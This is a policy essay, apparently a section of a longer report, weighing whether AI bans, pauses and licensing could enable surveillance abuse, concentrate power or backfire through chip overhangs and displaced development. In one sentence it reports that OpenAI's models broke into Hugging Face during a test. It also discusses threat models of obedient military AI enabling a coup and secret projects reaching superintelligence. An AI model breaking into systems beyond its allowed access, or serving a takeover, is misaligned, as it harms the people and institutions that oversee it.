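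The government collected records of most Americans' phone calls for more than a decade. The public found out in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked a secret court order. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the Patriot Act had never authorised the programme, and Congress banned it a month later. The system did correct itself, but it took nearly 14 years and someone had to break the law to start the process. Secret programmes are also hard to challenge in court. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a case against Section 702 by five votes to four because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was watching them.

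Section 702 lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) says it was meant to give key parts of a secret Bush-era programme a legal basis. The agencies also collect messages from Americans in contact with the targets, and FBI analysts have improperly searched these for information about people connected to the 2021 Capitol riot, racial justice protesters and politicians. Analysts also searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to a letter from a coalition of advocacy groups quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*. Engadget's *Congress lets decades-old spying law lapse amid Trump's controversial DNI nomination* reports that the court overseeing the programme found tens of thousands of improper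 searches in 2017 and 2018 alone.

Oversight appears to have reduced the problem, but the size of the reduction is now disputed. The FBI's count of its searches for Americans' data fell from nearly 3 million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023, although a single hacking investigation accounted for more than half of the earlier figure. The bureau now claims that more than 99% of its searches follow the rules. But according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, analysts used filters to pull up Americans' messages without logging this as a search, so nobody could audit it. The surveillance court complained about the filters in March 2026 but approved another year of collection. WIRED's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* reports that the government had still not published the ruling after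 its own deadline passed in September.

In June 2026 Congress let Section 702 lapse for the first time. President Trump had picked Bill Pulte, a loyalist with no known national security experience, as acting intelligence director, and Democrats refused to extend Section 702 because they feared he would misuse the data. Some Republicans joined them, and a temporary extension failed in the House, 198 to 218. Lawmakers saw a danger of abuse and withheld the power, which is roughly what a supporter of checks and balances would want.

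But the surveillance did not stop. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the law lets collection continue until the court's yearly approval expires, which will be on 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. Anyone who writes an end date into an AI law should therefore check whether enforcement will also stop on that date.

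Other democracies have similar records. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and within weeks the police put at least 24 climate activists under house arrest during a UN summit. Parliament extended the emergency six times, then ended it in 2017 by moving several of its powers into ordinary law. After bombings in Madrid and London, the European Union required telecoms companies to store data on everybody's calls, and its highest court struck the rule down in 2014.

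These cases suggest a change to the invented probabilities in the previous section, which gave misuse and failed correction a 30% chance each. For surveillance in democracies, some misuse looks closer to certain than to 30%, but none of these countries lost its elections or courts because of it. If misuse has an 80% chance and failed correction 10%, the chance of permanent tyranny comes to 0.8%, almost the same as before. Far more of the harm would then come from abuses that people eventually correct. (The 10% is for a country with a free press and independent courts, and a global regime would include many countries with neither.)

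### Nuclear and chemical controls

American nuclear secrecy has mostly affected people who chose to work on weapons. They went through background checks and could lose their careers if officials doubted their loyalty, as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did in 1954. Secrecy occasionally affected other people too. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, though the author had used only unclassified sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after other publications had printed similar information.

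Officials also used nuclear secrecy for purposes unrelated to weapons. In a 1947 memo, the Atomic Energy Commission told staff to withhold documents about radiation experiments on humans if the documents might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The full story did not come out until the 1990s. This abuse would be easy to repeat under an AI ban, since a department that decides which AI research is too dangerous to publish could also hide its own mistakes.

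International nuclear safeguards are much less troubling. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) use cameras, seals and measurements at about 1,300 sites to check that countries have not diverted uranium or plutonium to weapons. The agency gained wider access in the 1990s, after Iraq hid a weapons programme from it, and can now take environmental samples and visit some places at 24 hours' notice. Inspections became more intrusive but still concerned nuclear material and the people who handle it. The inspectors cannot arrest anyone, and there is little sign that governments have used safeguards to control their own citizens.

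The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the closer comparison, because the chemicals it covers have many uses. Thiodiglycol can be turned into mustard gas, but companies have also used it in pen ink. The treaty took effect in 1997 and forbids everyone, including governments, to make or keep chemical weapons. Its inspectors visit around 240 of several thousand industrial sites each year. Most visits come with several days' notice and last no more than a day, and companies can shield trade secrets unrelated to the inspection. In the United States, inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in.

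The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is held for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in an amount that fits that purpose. This prevents a country from escaping the ban by inventing a new poison, but it also gives prosecutors wide discretion. Carol Anne Bond of Pennsylvania spread irritating chemicals on the door and mailbox of a former friend who was having a baby with Bond's husband. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the convention, and she was sentenced to six years in prison. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the conviction in 2014.

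A prosecutor could use the broad wording of the Sanders-Casar bill in the same way, against someone its sponsors never had in mind. Courts might well stop this, as they did in Bond's case, but that took several years.

Democracies have also given up some technologies without policing anyone outside the government. The United States abandoned nuclear-powered aircraft and radiological weapons, and most countries that began or considered a nuclear weapons programme dropped it. These were government projects, so ending them mostly meant cutting a budget. Cutting a government budget would not stop private companies that expect to make a lot of money from AI.

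### What carries over to AI?

None of these cases involved a global ban on a technology in everyday use. The closest precedent is probably the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out the CFC gases in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemical companies soon had substitutes, so nobody had to give up refrigeration, but there may be no substitute for superintelligence.

| Control | Everyday uses of what it covers | Who is watched | Duration |
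|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Few, apart from electricity and medicine | Operators of about 1,300 sites | Over 50 years so far |
| Chemical inspections | Many | Several thousand plants | Since 1997 |
| Section 702 | Nearly all communication | About 270,000 foreign targets in 2023, and anyone in contact with them | Since 2008 |
| Short AI pause at large data centres | Nearly all computing | A few dozen companies | A few years |
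| Long global AI ban | Nearly all computing | Data centres at first, later perhaps researchers and owners of a few chips | Decades |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is evidence that a general-purpose technology can be controlled without watching everyone who uses it. Its inspectors check plants that could hold dangerous quantities of chemicals, not people who use everyday products made with them, such as ballpoint pens. Chip inspections could work the same way until training became cheap enough to do without large facilities that inspectors could check.

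How easily abuse comes to light also depends on how many people are involved and whether they know about it. A chemical company knows when it is being inspected and can hire lawyers to object. Most of the people whose messages the FBI searched never found out, which is a large part of why the abuse took so long to correct. A ban enforced through open inspections of companies would therefore be safer than one enforced through secret intelligence on individuals, even if officials had the same powers on paper. MIRI's draft treaty would rely on both.

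The effect of duration is harder to judge from these records. Inspections under the chemical weapons treaty have lasted almost 30 years without growing into anything worse, while the French police misused their emergency powers within a month. A long ban is probably most harmful when enforcement has to keep expanding, as it would if officials had to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips. A longer ban also gives a bad government more chances to inherit the enforcement system.

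AI differs most from the precedents in that the people who control it can use it for surveillance, and it is very good at this. Nuclear weapons made presidents more powerful but don't help them find dissidents, and overseeing chemical plants doesn't help an official read anyone's messages. The coalition opposed to renewing Section 702 warns that AI already makes it much cheaper to compile and analyse data about Americans' habits, associations and beliefs.

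Even if governments obeyed a ban on superintelligence themselves, officials could probably keep using many existing AI systems for surveillance under both the Sanders-Casar bill and MIRI's treaty. An exemption for the military or the intelligence agencies would be more dangerous, because the enforcers could keep improving a technology that nobody else was allowed to build. The chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, required governments to destroy their own stockpiles.

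## Do restrictions put AI in fewer hands?

A restriction could concentrate power even if officials enforced it honestly. Suppose an honest licensing authority decides that only three companies and the armed forces can handle a very powerful AI system safely, and refuses everyone else. Those four organisations would then have a system that newspapers, courts and rival companies lack, and they may be able to use it to get their way.

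If restrictions put AI in fewer hands, the danger depends on what the people who have it could do to those who don't. Governments license airlines, and this doesn't give the airlines control of the country. Exclusive access to an AI that could break into most computers, or plan a military campaign better than any general, might give its holders that control, especially if nobody else could catch up in time.

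### Howard's case against controlling development

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, made the best-known version of the argument that restrictions put AI in fewer hands. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards for developing the most capable models and suggested licences as one way to enforce them. Many of the researchers who wrote the white paper were connected to OpenAI or Google.

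Howard argues that nobody can make a general-purpose tool incapable of harm, whether it is a pen, a computer or an AI model. A regulator who insists that the model itself must be safe therefore has to keep people away from it. The public gets a restricted service such as ChatGPT, while the developer's own staff keep access to the full model. They can retrain it for new purposes, study how it works inside and use it to build the next one, so their advantage over the public grows.

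Howard then expects everyone who wants power to seek full access. Some would train their own model, which he thought cost about $100 million in 2023. Others would steal one, or get jobs at the companies that have models or the departments that regulate them. The groups that succeeded could become more powerful than any state, and the licensing board might be the most powerful of all. He warns that the effects may be impossible to undo.

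He would instead regulate how AI is used. Anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it and sometimes pass safety checks first, and anyone who did harm with a model would be liable. If criminals could make a pathogen with a laboratory's DNA printer, he would secure the printers, which is a smaller job than restricting all the world's computers. He also wants developers to publish powerful models so that defenders can use them.

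Howard says that controls on development would concentrate power, but also that they would fail, because models are easy to copy and gamers could pool their graphics cards to train new ones. These claims are in some tension, because the licensed companies won't keep their advantage for long if models leak that easily. Both can be true if the leaks mostly reach the rich and the ruthless, which is roughly what he predicts, but then several dangerous groups would have strong AI instead of a single monopoly.

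Howard also wrote that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release, so a rule that covered only products on sale would not have applied. Howard's later version of the distinction, in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), handles this case better. It separates *release*, giving other people a model's code and weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), from *deployment*, running the model as part of some system. A company can deploy a model internally, so rules on deployment could cover its tests. They would do much less to stop someone who downloads the weights and ignores the law.

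### Bengio's concession, and his remedy

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on the methods behind modern AI, signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, but he accepts part of Howard's argument. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he writes that licensing and limits on publishing very powerful models could harm democracy, because the people who control the few permitted laboratories may end up with far too much power.

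He also expects authoritarian rulers to make worse decisions about AI safety, because they face few checks, trust their own judgement too much and care mainly about staying in power. If he is right, concentrated control raises the chance of an AI catastrophe as well as the chance of tyranny.

As a remedy, Bengio proposes a network of nonprofit laboratories in several democracies. Governments would pay for most of the work but would not run the laboratories. The laboratories' only task would be to build safe AI that could defend people against dangerous AI, and their rules would forbid using this AI for military or economic dominance. They would share discoveries with one another, so if one country stopped being a democracy, or one laboratory lost control of a system, the others would have AI of about the same strength.

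A network of national laboratories would make a single winner less likely. But Bengio fears that attackers would study the laboratories' best work, so it would be kept secret. The gap between the network and the rest of the world could then be very large, and people outside would have to trust the network's rules. A government determined to seize its national laboratory could probably do so, and protection would then come from the laboratories abroad.

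For future systems, Bengio mostly rejects Howard's preference for openness. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he asks whether anyone should publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. An attacker can prepare such a weapon in secret, while defenders start looking for a cure only after people fall ill. Having more good people with AI than bad ones might therefore not be enough. Nobody can take back a published model either. He would rather make developers accept outside representatives in their governance and let trusted researchers examine the models under controlled conditions.

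Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, counts both "destructive chaos from weak actors" and concentration of power among strong ones as catastrophic risks. Measures that reduce one risk often increase the other, and much of his disagreement with Howard is about which risk is bigger. That depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, which may differ between fields such as computer security and biology.

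### A halt that ends with federal approval

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March. It would immediately stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre. The definition covers any site where people develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling that AI chips tend to need.

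The halt has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it. Some of the conditions concern electricity bills, union jobs and the consent of nearby communities. The first is that the federal government must "review and approve" AI products before release, to ensure that they are "safe and effective" and do not threaten the well-being of working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". The bill doesn't define "safe and effective" or say which agency would decide. (A later Congress could simply repeal the halt without meeting any of the conditions, so the list is more a political commitment than a legal barrier.)

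Companies that own data centres could keep running them but not upgrade them, while a newcomer would have to rent from an existing owner. The approval condition also covers only *release*, so unless the later laws went further, a company could use an unapproved system internally while the public waited. This is the gap that Howard describes. The Sanders-Casar bill of September avoids this problem for the systems it forbids, because it also covers use inside a company.

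The moratorium bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Almost no country has such laws, so foreign developers would lose access to new American hardware while American companies kept what they had. But the bill has no exemption for military or other government data centres, so the government could not keep building what companies were forbidden to build.

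The sponsors of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act want less concentration. Sanders said in a speech that a moratorium would give people time to make sure AI benefits working families, "not just a handful of billionaires". Mother Jones (2026) quoted the speech but described the bill as very unlikely to pass. Sanders's Senate office presents the approval rule as a way to stop executives from releasing harmful products (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

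The phrase "safe and effective" comes from American drug regulation, where it has a fairly clear meaning. A drug's maker names the disease it treats, and trials show whether it works. A chatbot has no single purpose, so officials would have to decide what it should be effective at and which of its answers count as harmful.

The Dossier's *'Safe and Effective'*, a fiercely partisan attack on the bill, predicts that officials would use this freedom for censorship. If they disliked a model's answers on elections or climate change, they could keep it off the market without banning it by never approving it. The article gives no good evidence that the sponsors intend this. But the sponsors would not run the system, and a company would find it harder to fight an endless review in court than a ban.

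Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives on the Dwarkesh Podcast, makes a similar argument about the vocabulary of AI safety in general. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, he worries about how a government could apply terms such as "mass persuasion risk", "threats to national security" and "autonomy risk". It could call a model manipulative for telling people that the president's tariffs are a mistake, or a threat to national security for refusing to help with mass surveillance. It might call any model with its own sense of right and wrong an autonomy risk.

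American courts are very suspicious of rules that require official permission to publish, which would be a real obstacle to this kind of censorship, but they have not settled how far that protection extends to what an AI model writes. Lawmakers could also limit officials to a narrow test, such as whether a model gives serious help in making a nerve agent, which would leave them little excuse to examine its opinions on tariffs. Patel would ban specific destructive uses, such as launching cyberattacks, and limit how governments may use AI. He accepts that some regulation is inevitable and could help companies coordinate on safety, but says he doesn't know how to design a regulator that wouldn't tempt a would-be despot.

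### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Patel was writing about a real dispute in February 2026, when the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential* describes two rather contradictory threats the department made in response: to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to train a model that would obey military orders, or to declare the company a "supply chain risk".

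It chose the supply chain designation. A speaker in a Hoover Institution discussion soon afterwards said that this barred defence contractors such as Microsoft from using Anthropic's models in their work for the department, and that Anthropic had sued. Neither law concerns AI safety. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to keep factories supplying the Korean War, and Patel says the supply chain power was meant to keep parts from the Chinese company Huawei out of American military equipment.

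The department had reason to worry about depending on a supplier that could cut it off over a disagreement about what counts as mass surveillance, and Patel says he would probably have refused the deal in its position. But he objects to the department's attempt to punish a company for not selling on the government's terms. Anthropic was also not refusing to work with the military. Amodei said in a statement that the department and other security agencies already used the company's models extensively, including for intelligence analysis and operational planning.

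This is fairly good evidence that officials will use whatever legal powers they have to push an AI company towards ends other than safety. In this case, they wanted the company to remove a safeguard. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* concludes that the supply chain law should probably be repealed because the government has shown that it can't use it responsibly. A licensing law would make it easier for officials to apply this kind of pressure, since they could delay a company's next model without stretching the meaning of an old law.

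But the government had all this leverage without a licensing law. Patel points out that the government also controls power plant permits, enforces antitrust law and has contracts with the companies that supply Anthropic with chips and money. A licence would add to that leverage, but it's hard to say by how much.

Some commentators saw the dispute as a lesson for people who had asked for more government control of AI. 80,000 Hours' *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026) replies that supporters of regulation always cared about *how* the government gets involved and what it is trying to achieve. This answers the charge of hypocrisy, but those supporters can't choose who will run the regulator after the next election.

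### Security exemptions and coups

The most dangerous restriction of this kind would allow only the armed forces or the intelligence agencies to have strong AI. Soldiers who refuse orders can bring down a regime or stop a coup, and Patel gives the example of the East German border guards who would not shoot at the crowds when the Berlin Wall fell.

If agencies under the president were the only ones with AI systems that obey any order, a small group might be able to take over without persuading thousands of soldiers and officials to help. Legislators, judges and journalists would have weaker AI for discovering or resisting the plot. The group might not need an open coup, because it could monitor its opponents and win one confrontation after another until elections no longer mattered.

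For this to work, the agencies' AI would have to be much stronger than civilian AI, it would have to follow illegal orders, and nobody else in government could have the power to switch it off. Each condition suggests a safeguard. For the second, Patel wants AI systems to have robust morals of their own so that they would refuse to fire on a crowd, but a regulator worried about losing control of AI may want to forbid systems that disobey.

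Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, thinks that a government convinced of AI's importance would certainly build it for the military. He says the United States has done this with every powerful new technology for a century. Nuclear-powered aircraft and radiological weapons partly fit this pattern, since the United States researched both before abandoning them. His prediction is weaker if officials come to believe that superintelligence would kill its owners too, because they would have little reason to want it. MIRI's draft treaty and the moratorium bill would both bind governments as well as companies, but neither has passed a legislature, where defence officials would have good reason to ask for an exemption.

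### Do pauses protect the leading companies?

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, supported some kind of slowdown, and smaller companies accused them of protecting their lead. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) quotes David Bellamy, a scientist at an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates, who estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best. He expects that whoever has the strongest model would dominate the market under a freeze. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warns that rivals would have to sell themselves or close. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down.

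Both the smaller and the larger companies have money at stake, so neither side's claims are strong evidence on their own. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts more of the blame on the state. In *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, Huddleston and DeHaven say the greatest risk is that the government gets the power to pick winners at all. In another Cato piece, *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, Huddleston (2026) argues that there are better solutions than shutting down innovation.

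Whether a pause protects the leading developers depends on its terms. Bellamy's institute could catch up in about six months if the law capped everyone at the level of today's best model, but the gap would stay if the law stopped all training. A limit below the level of the best existing models, such as the training limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, would also protect those models' owners. Better training methods would help rivals catch up under that limit, unless the treaty's restrictions on research prevented that too.

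A freeze may still be better for rivals than no freeze if the leader is improving faster than they are, though it hurts them if they are catching up. For example, suppose a leader's AI is twice as good as a rival's on some measure and doubles every six months, while the rival's doubles every nine. After three years the leader's AI has improved 64-fold and the rival's 16-fold, so the leader is ahead by 8 to 1. A freeze at the start would have kept the ratio at 2 to 1. These figures are invented, but Howard himself argues that companies with the best models can use them to build better ones faster than anyone else.

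Dominating a market is also much less than dominating a society. A company that sells the best chatbot for three years because of a pause may overcharge its customers and ruin its competitors. It could cause a catastrophe only if it had AI strong enough to overpower its rivals and the state, and a pause that binds the leading companies stops them from building such AI.

### Which restrictions create the gap?

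Supporters of restrictions reply that a few companies already control the most advanced AI, even without a ban. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders, and Bengio expects the rising cost of training to keep the number of builders small. A critic therefore has to show that a restriction would increase concentration beyond what would happen anyway. Some remedies for concentration don't forbid any AI system. Ramzanali and Wheeler would bar model builders from charging more or providing slower service to companies that compete with their products. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* calls for academics, companies and nonprofits to develop and evaluate the most advanced models.

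Spreading AI widely does not remove the danger posed by the state either. Patel estimates that running an openly available model on footage from all 100 million security cameras in America, at one frame every ten seconds, would cost about $30 billion a year. He expects the cost to fall tenfold each year. The government could then watch everyone without the leading companies' help, whatever limits they set. A halt that stopped AI from getting cheaper would delay such surveillance.

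The other main reply is that a ban creates no gap between governments and companies if it binds both. The argument about concentration therefore applies much more strongly to some restrictions than to others.

| Restriction | Who keeps the stronger AI | How well the argument applies |
|---|---|---|
| Ban with a security exemption | Armed forces and intelligence agencies | Very well |
| Ban on publishing powerful models | Companies that sell access to their own | Well |
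| Licensing or approval before release | Licence holders, and developers using unreleased systems | Well, but less if many can get licences and the rules cover internal use |
| Export controls on chips | Companies in the exporting country and its allies | Well between countries, poorly within them |
| Halt to new data centres | Owners of existing ones | Partly |
| Short pause for all developers | Companies already ahead, at about today's level | Weakly |
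| Ban that binds governments too | Nobody, if everyone obeys | Poorly |

The second row is relevant to current policy. In July 2026 the White House and Congress were considering proposals to ban or severely limit models that anyone can download, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*, an opinion piece prompted by a strong Chinese model of this type. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether such limits would control a dangerous capability or only determine who can use it easily. If determined attackers can get the capability elsewhere, the limits mainly keep it from people who obey the law.

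If one project secretly broke a universal ban and reached superintelligence while everyone else obeyed, it would face no rival of similar strength, whereas in an open race several others might be only months behind. The ban makes such a project less likely but more dangerous if it succeeds. Inspecting governments reliably therefore matters at least as much as inspecting companies, because a government can more easily hide a large data centre and already has an army.

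## Can a pause backfire without any tyranny?

A pause could make a catastrophe more likely even if every official behaved honestly and nobody gained power from it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists 14 ways a pause, or the campaign for one, could do harm. One is a drift towards totalitarian enforcement. The table groups the others by mechanism. As before, *a* is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe and *b* is the chance that something else does.

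| Mechanism | What could happen | What it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Overhang | Chips and methods improve during the halt, and AI then advances explosively | *a* |
| Displacement | Work moves to less careful developers, less cooperative states, armies or secret programmes | Mostly *a* |
| Conflict | Countries compete harder over AI, cheat, or accuse each other of cheating | *a* and *b* |
| Social damage | A recession sets groups against each other, some campaigners turn violent, and opinion polarises | Mostly *b* |
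| Lost influence | An early pause looks pointless, a predicted disaster fails to arrive, or AI companies push back, and people who warn of danger lose their audience | *a* |
| Bad rules | Companies put their effort into paperwork instead of real dangers | *a* |
| Going without | The world waits longer, perhaps forever, for AI that could have protected it | *b* |

Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these are, and he isn't opposed to pausing. He would move quickly towards very capable AI, then be ready to pause briefly before deploying it widely. He also grants that campaigns for a pause may do some good even when they fail, for instance by attracting money to safety research.

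The fear of lost influence has had one mild test. AI companies ignored the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause, and no catastrophe followed in those six months. Three years later, legislators in two countries introduced bills to ban superintelligence, so the letter doesn't seem to have discredited the cause for long.

### The jump when a pause ends

An overhang is a stock of unused chips or methods that lets AI advance abruptly once a pause ends. Suppose a law stops all large training runs for five years but lets people keep making and buying chips, and the world's AI computing power doubles every year. When the pause ends, the world has 2^5 = 32 times as much computing power. A developer that uses the same share as before can then train a system with 32 times the compute of its last one.

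Without the halt, the developer would have reached the same size through five systems, each twice as large as the one before, with a year to find the faults in each. The halt removes the four intermediate systems, from which people would have learned, and leaves the fifth-year system no larger. Astral Codex Ten objects to a simple pause on these grounds, arguing that it replaces gradual progress with sudden progress.

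The size of the jump depends on what keeps growing. Better training methods act like extra compute, so the two growth rates multiply.

| What grows during the halt | Yearly factor | First system after five years, compared with the last one before |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar, doubling every 2.5 years | 1.3 | 4 times |
| Stock of AI chips, doubling every year | 2 | 32 times |
| Stock of AI chips doubling, and methods improving threefold | 6 | About 7,800 times |
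| Methods only, slowed by limits on research | 1.3 | About 4 times |

The first row uses the 2006 to 2021 trend that Nora Belrose cited in 2023. At that rate, the jump would be 16-fold after ten years and 256-fold after twenty.

A large jump would require four things. People must keep buying chips they can't use for training, which is plausible while they need chips to run existing models, but they would probably buy fewer. Compute must be what limits AI, because otherwise 32 times as much of it won't produce a much better system. Engineers who haven't done a large training run for five years must be able to manage one far bigger than any before. And the law must end all at once. If it instead let the largest permitted run double every six months, developers would take two and a half years to use up a 32-fold overhang. Belrose doubts that governments would manage such a careful exit, because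 by then there would be a bitter political fight over when to lift the pause.

History offers little support for the fear that AI would leap forward after a pause. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI Impacts looked for technologies that stalled while an important input, such as engines for vehicles, kept improving, and then leapt forward. It found none. A discussion of the post mentions two partial cases, land speed records and the American navy between the world wars, but the catch-up in speed records didn't last and the navy's growth probably had more to do with international politics. One reader objected that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, while AI might be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses. That is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the historical record, though it doesn't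 show that a leap would happen.

A cap on chips removes most of the problem. If the stock of chips stays fixed and limits on research slow the improvement of methods to 1.3 times a year, the jump after five years is about fourfold (last row). Whether a proposal creates an overhang therefore depends on what it stops. The Sanders-Casar bill pauses training, so companies could probably keep adding chips while they waited for the new department. The separate bill to halt data centre construction would prevent that in the United States.

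Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China, would deliberately let chips accumulate. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published a widely read warning about AI in 2025 and wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that the deal would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 while compute grew roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The plan's designers estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. By that estimate, if the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks (5 × 5 = 25 times faster). If the deal collapsed in 2040, the explosion would take about a day.

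Forethought would instead start by banning new data centres and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. One drawback is that, with less compute, developers may have to rely on smaller models that reason in strings of numbers nobody can read, rather than very large models that reason in text people can check. Another is that better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but it prefers to limit hardware first because that is easier to reverse. A government can allow more chips later, but it would have to destroy chips to undo a large build-up.

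How much an overhang matters also depends on how dangerous AI already was. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster adds very little to *a*. If the danger was 10%, and shortages of compute would have prevented an explosion, the overhang could be the main cause of the catastrophe.

### When the work moves elsewhere

A ban that stops only careful developers may hand the lead to careless ones. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a 2025 post on the ban proposed in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this a "change of the winner". It argues that this should worry anyone who puts the chance of an existential disaster between 10% and 90% and thinks the chance depends on who builds superintelligence first.

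Let *p* be the chance that today's leading developers would cause a catastrophe, *q* the same chance for whoever would replace them, and *s* the chance that the ban stops everyone. Leaving aside what happens after the ban ends, it reduces the danger from AI only if

(1 − *s*) × *q* < *p*.

If *p* is 10% and *q* is 40%, the ban has to work more than 75% of the time. If *p* is 60% and *q* is 80%, it has to work only 25% of the time. Pessimists about AI can therefore reasonably support a ban that optimists should reject as too likely to fail.

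In a reply to the post, a defender of the ban points out that secret projects can exist without one, and that a good ban leaves them with fewer chips and less money. On this view, a ban makes secret projects rarer, but a *bad* ban might make the remaining ones more likely to win. The post also warns that companies would race harder once a ban looked likely. The defender agrees that some reckless work might happen sooner, but adds that it would involve weaker systems, and that companies might behave better to try to show that no ban was needed.

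*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* includes a short story in which the United States shuts down its AI companies after a frightening film. Researchers move to India and Australia, while China and others continue their work. Within one to four years the world is back where it started, except that the work now happens in places with less concern for safety. The paper's stories are meant to illustrate patterns, not to make predictions. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a related argument, that democracies must stay ahead of China because AI will soon be powerful enough for governments to repress people on an unprecedented scale. Anthropic would profit from policies that held back its Chinese competitors, but the danger it describes doesn't depend on its motives.

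AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that research moves less readily than these arguments assume. Most innovation in an industry comes from one or a few cities, and when regulation crushes such a cluster, the work often stops. Russia and China relaxed their rules and approved Covid vaccines before Western countries did, but the vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West. The comparison is weaker for AI because people can do AI research remotely, and China already has strong AI companies that could keep working without any research having to move there.

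The best-known case of restricted work moving into secrecy is the Soviet biological weapons programme. The United States gave up its own programme in 1969. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention along with the Soviet Union and dozens of other countries. The convention banned developing or possessing these weapons but provided for no inspections. Soviet leaders then expanded their programme, largely through a new organisation that posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines and eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

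In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and Western governments learned how big the Soviet biological weapons programme was only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

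The Biological Weapons Convention didn't create the Soviet programme, which went back to the 1920s. But for two decades the Soviet Union, which was careless about safety and lied about accidents, did the most advanced work in the field while its main rival had stopped. A similar AI programme could be worse, because the first country to build superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage, which the Soviet Union never got from its weapons. Still, the convention probably did some good despite the cheating. AI Impacts notes that no country openly has a biological weapons programme today.

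An AI treaty with inspections would be harder to cheat on than a biological weapons treaty, because the largest data centres are easy to spot, whereas a vaccine plant can hide a weapons laboratory. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the plan's designers that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips. That would leave 150,000 untraced out of every 10 million, more than xAI's Colossus data centre had when it opened in 2024. A secret project would still have to gather those chips in one place, or link them, without anyone noticing.

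Work can also move within a country. If a pause exempts national security, Bostrom expects AI development to shift from companies to the armed forces, with less openness, more interest in destructive uses and perhaps less competent work on alignment. With weaker alignment work, a military laboratory could lose control of a system even if its commanders had no wish to seize power.

### Suspected cheating, recession and radicalisation

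A treaty that everyone obeys can still cause a war if one side believes the other is cheating. Suppose inspectors catch 95% of violations but also mistakenly report one in 2% of the years when a country is honest. If the country cheats in 1% of years, about two-thirds of the reports will be false. Even a country that never cheats has a one in three chance of at least one false accusation over 20 years.

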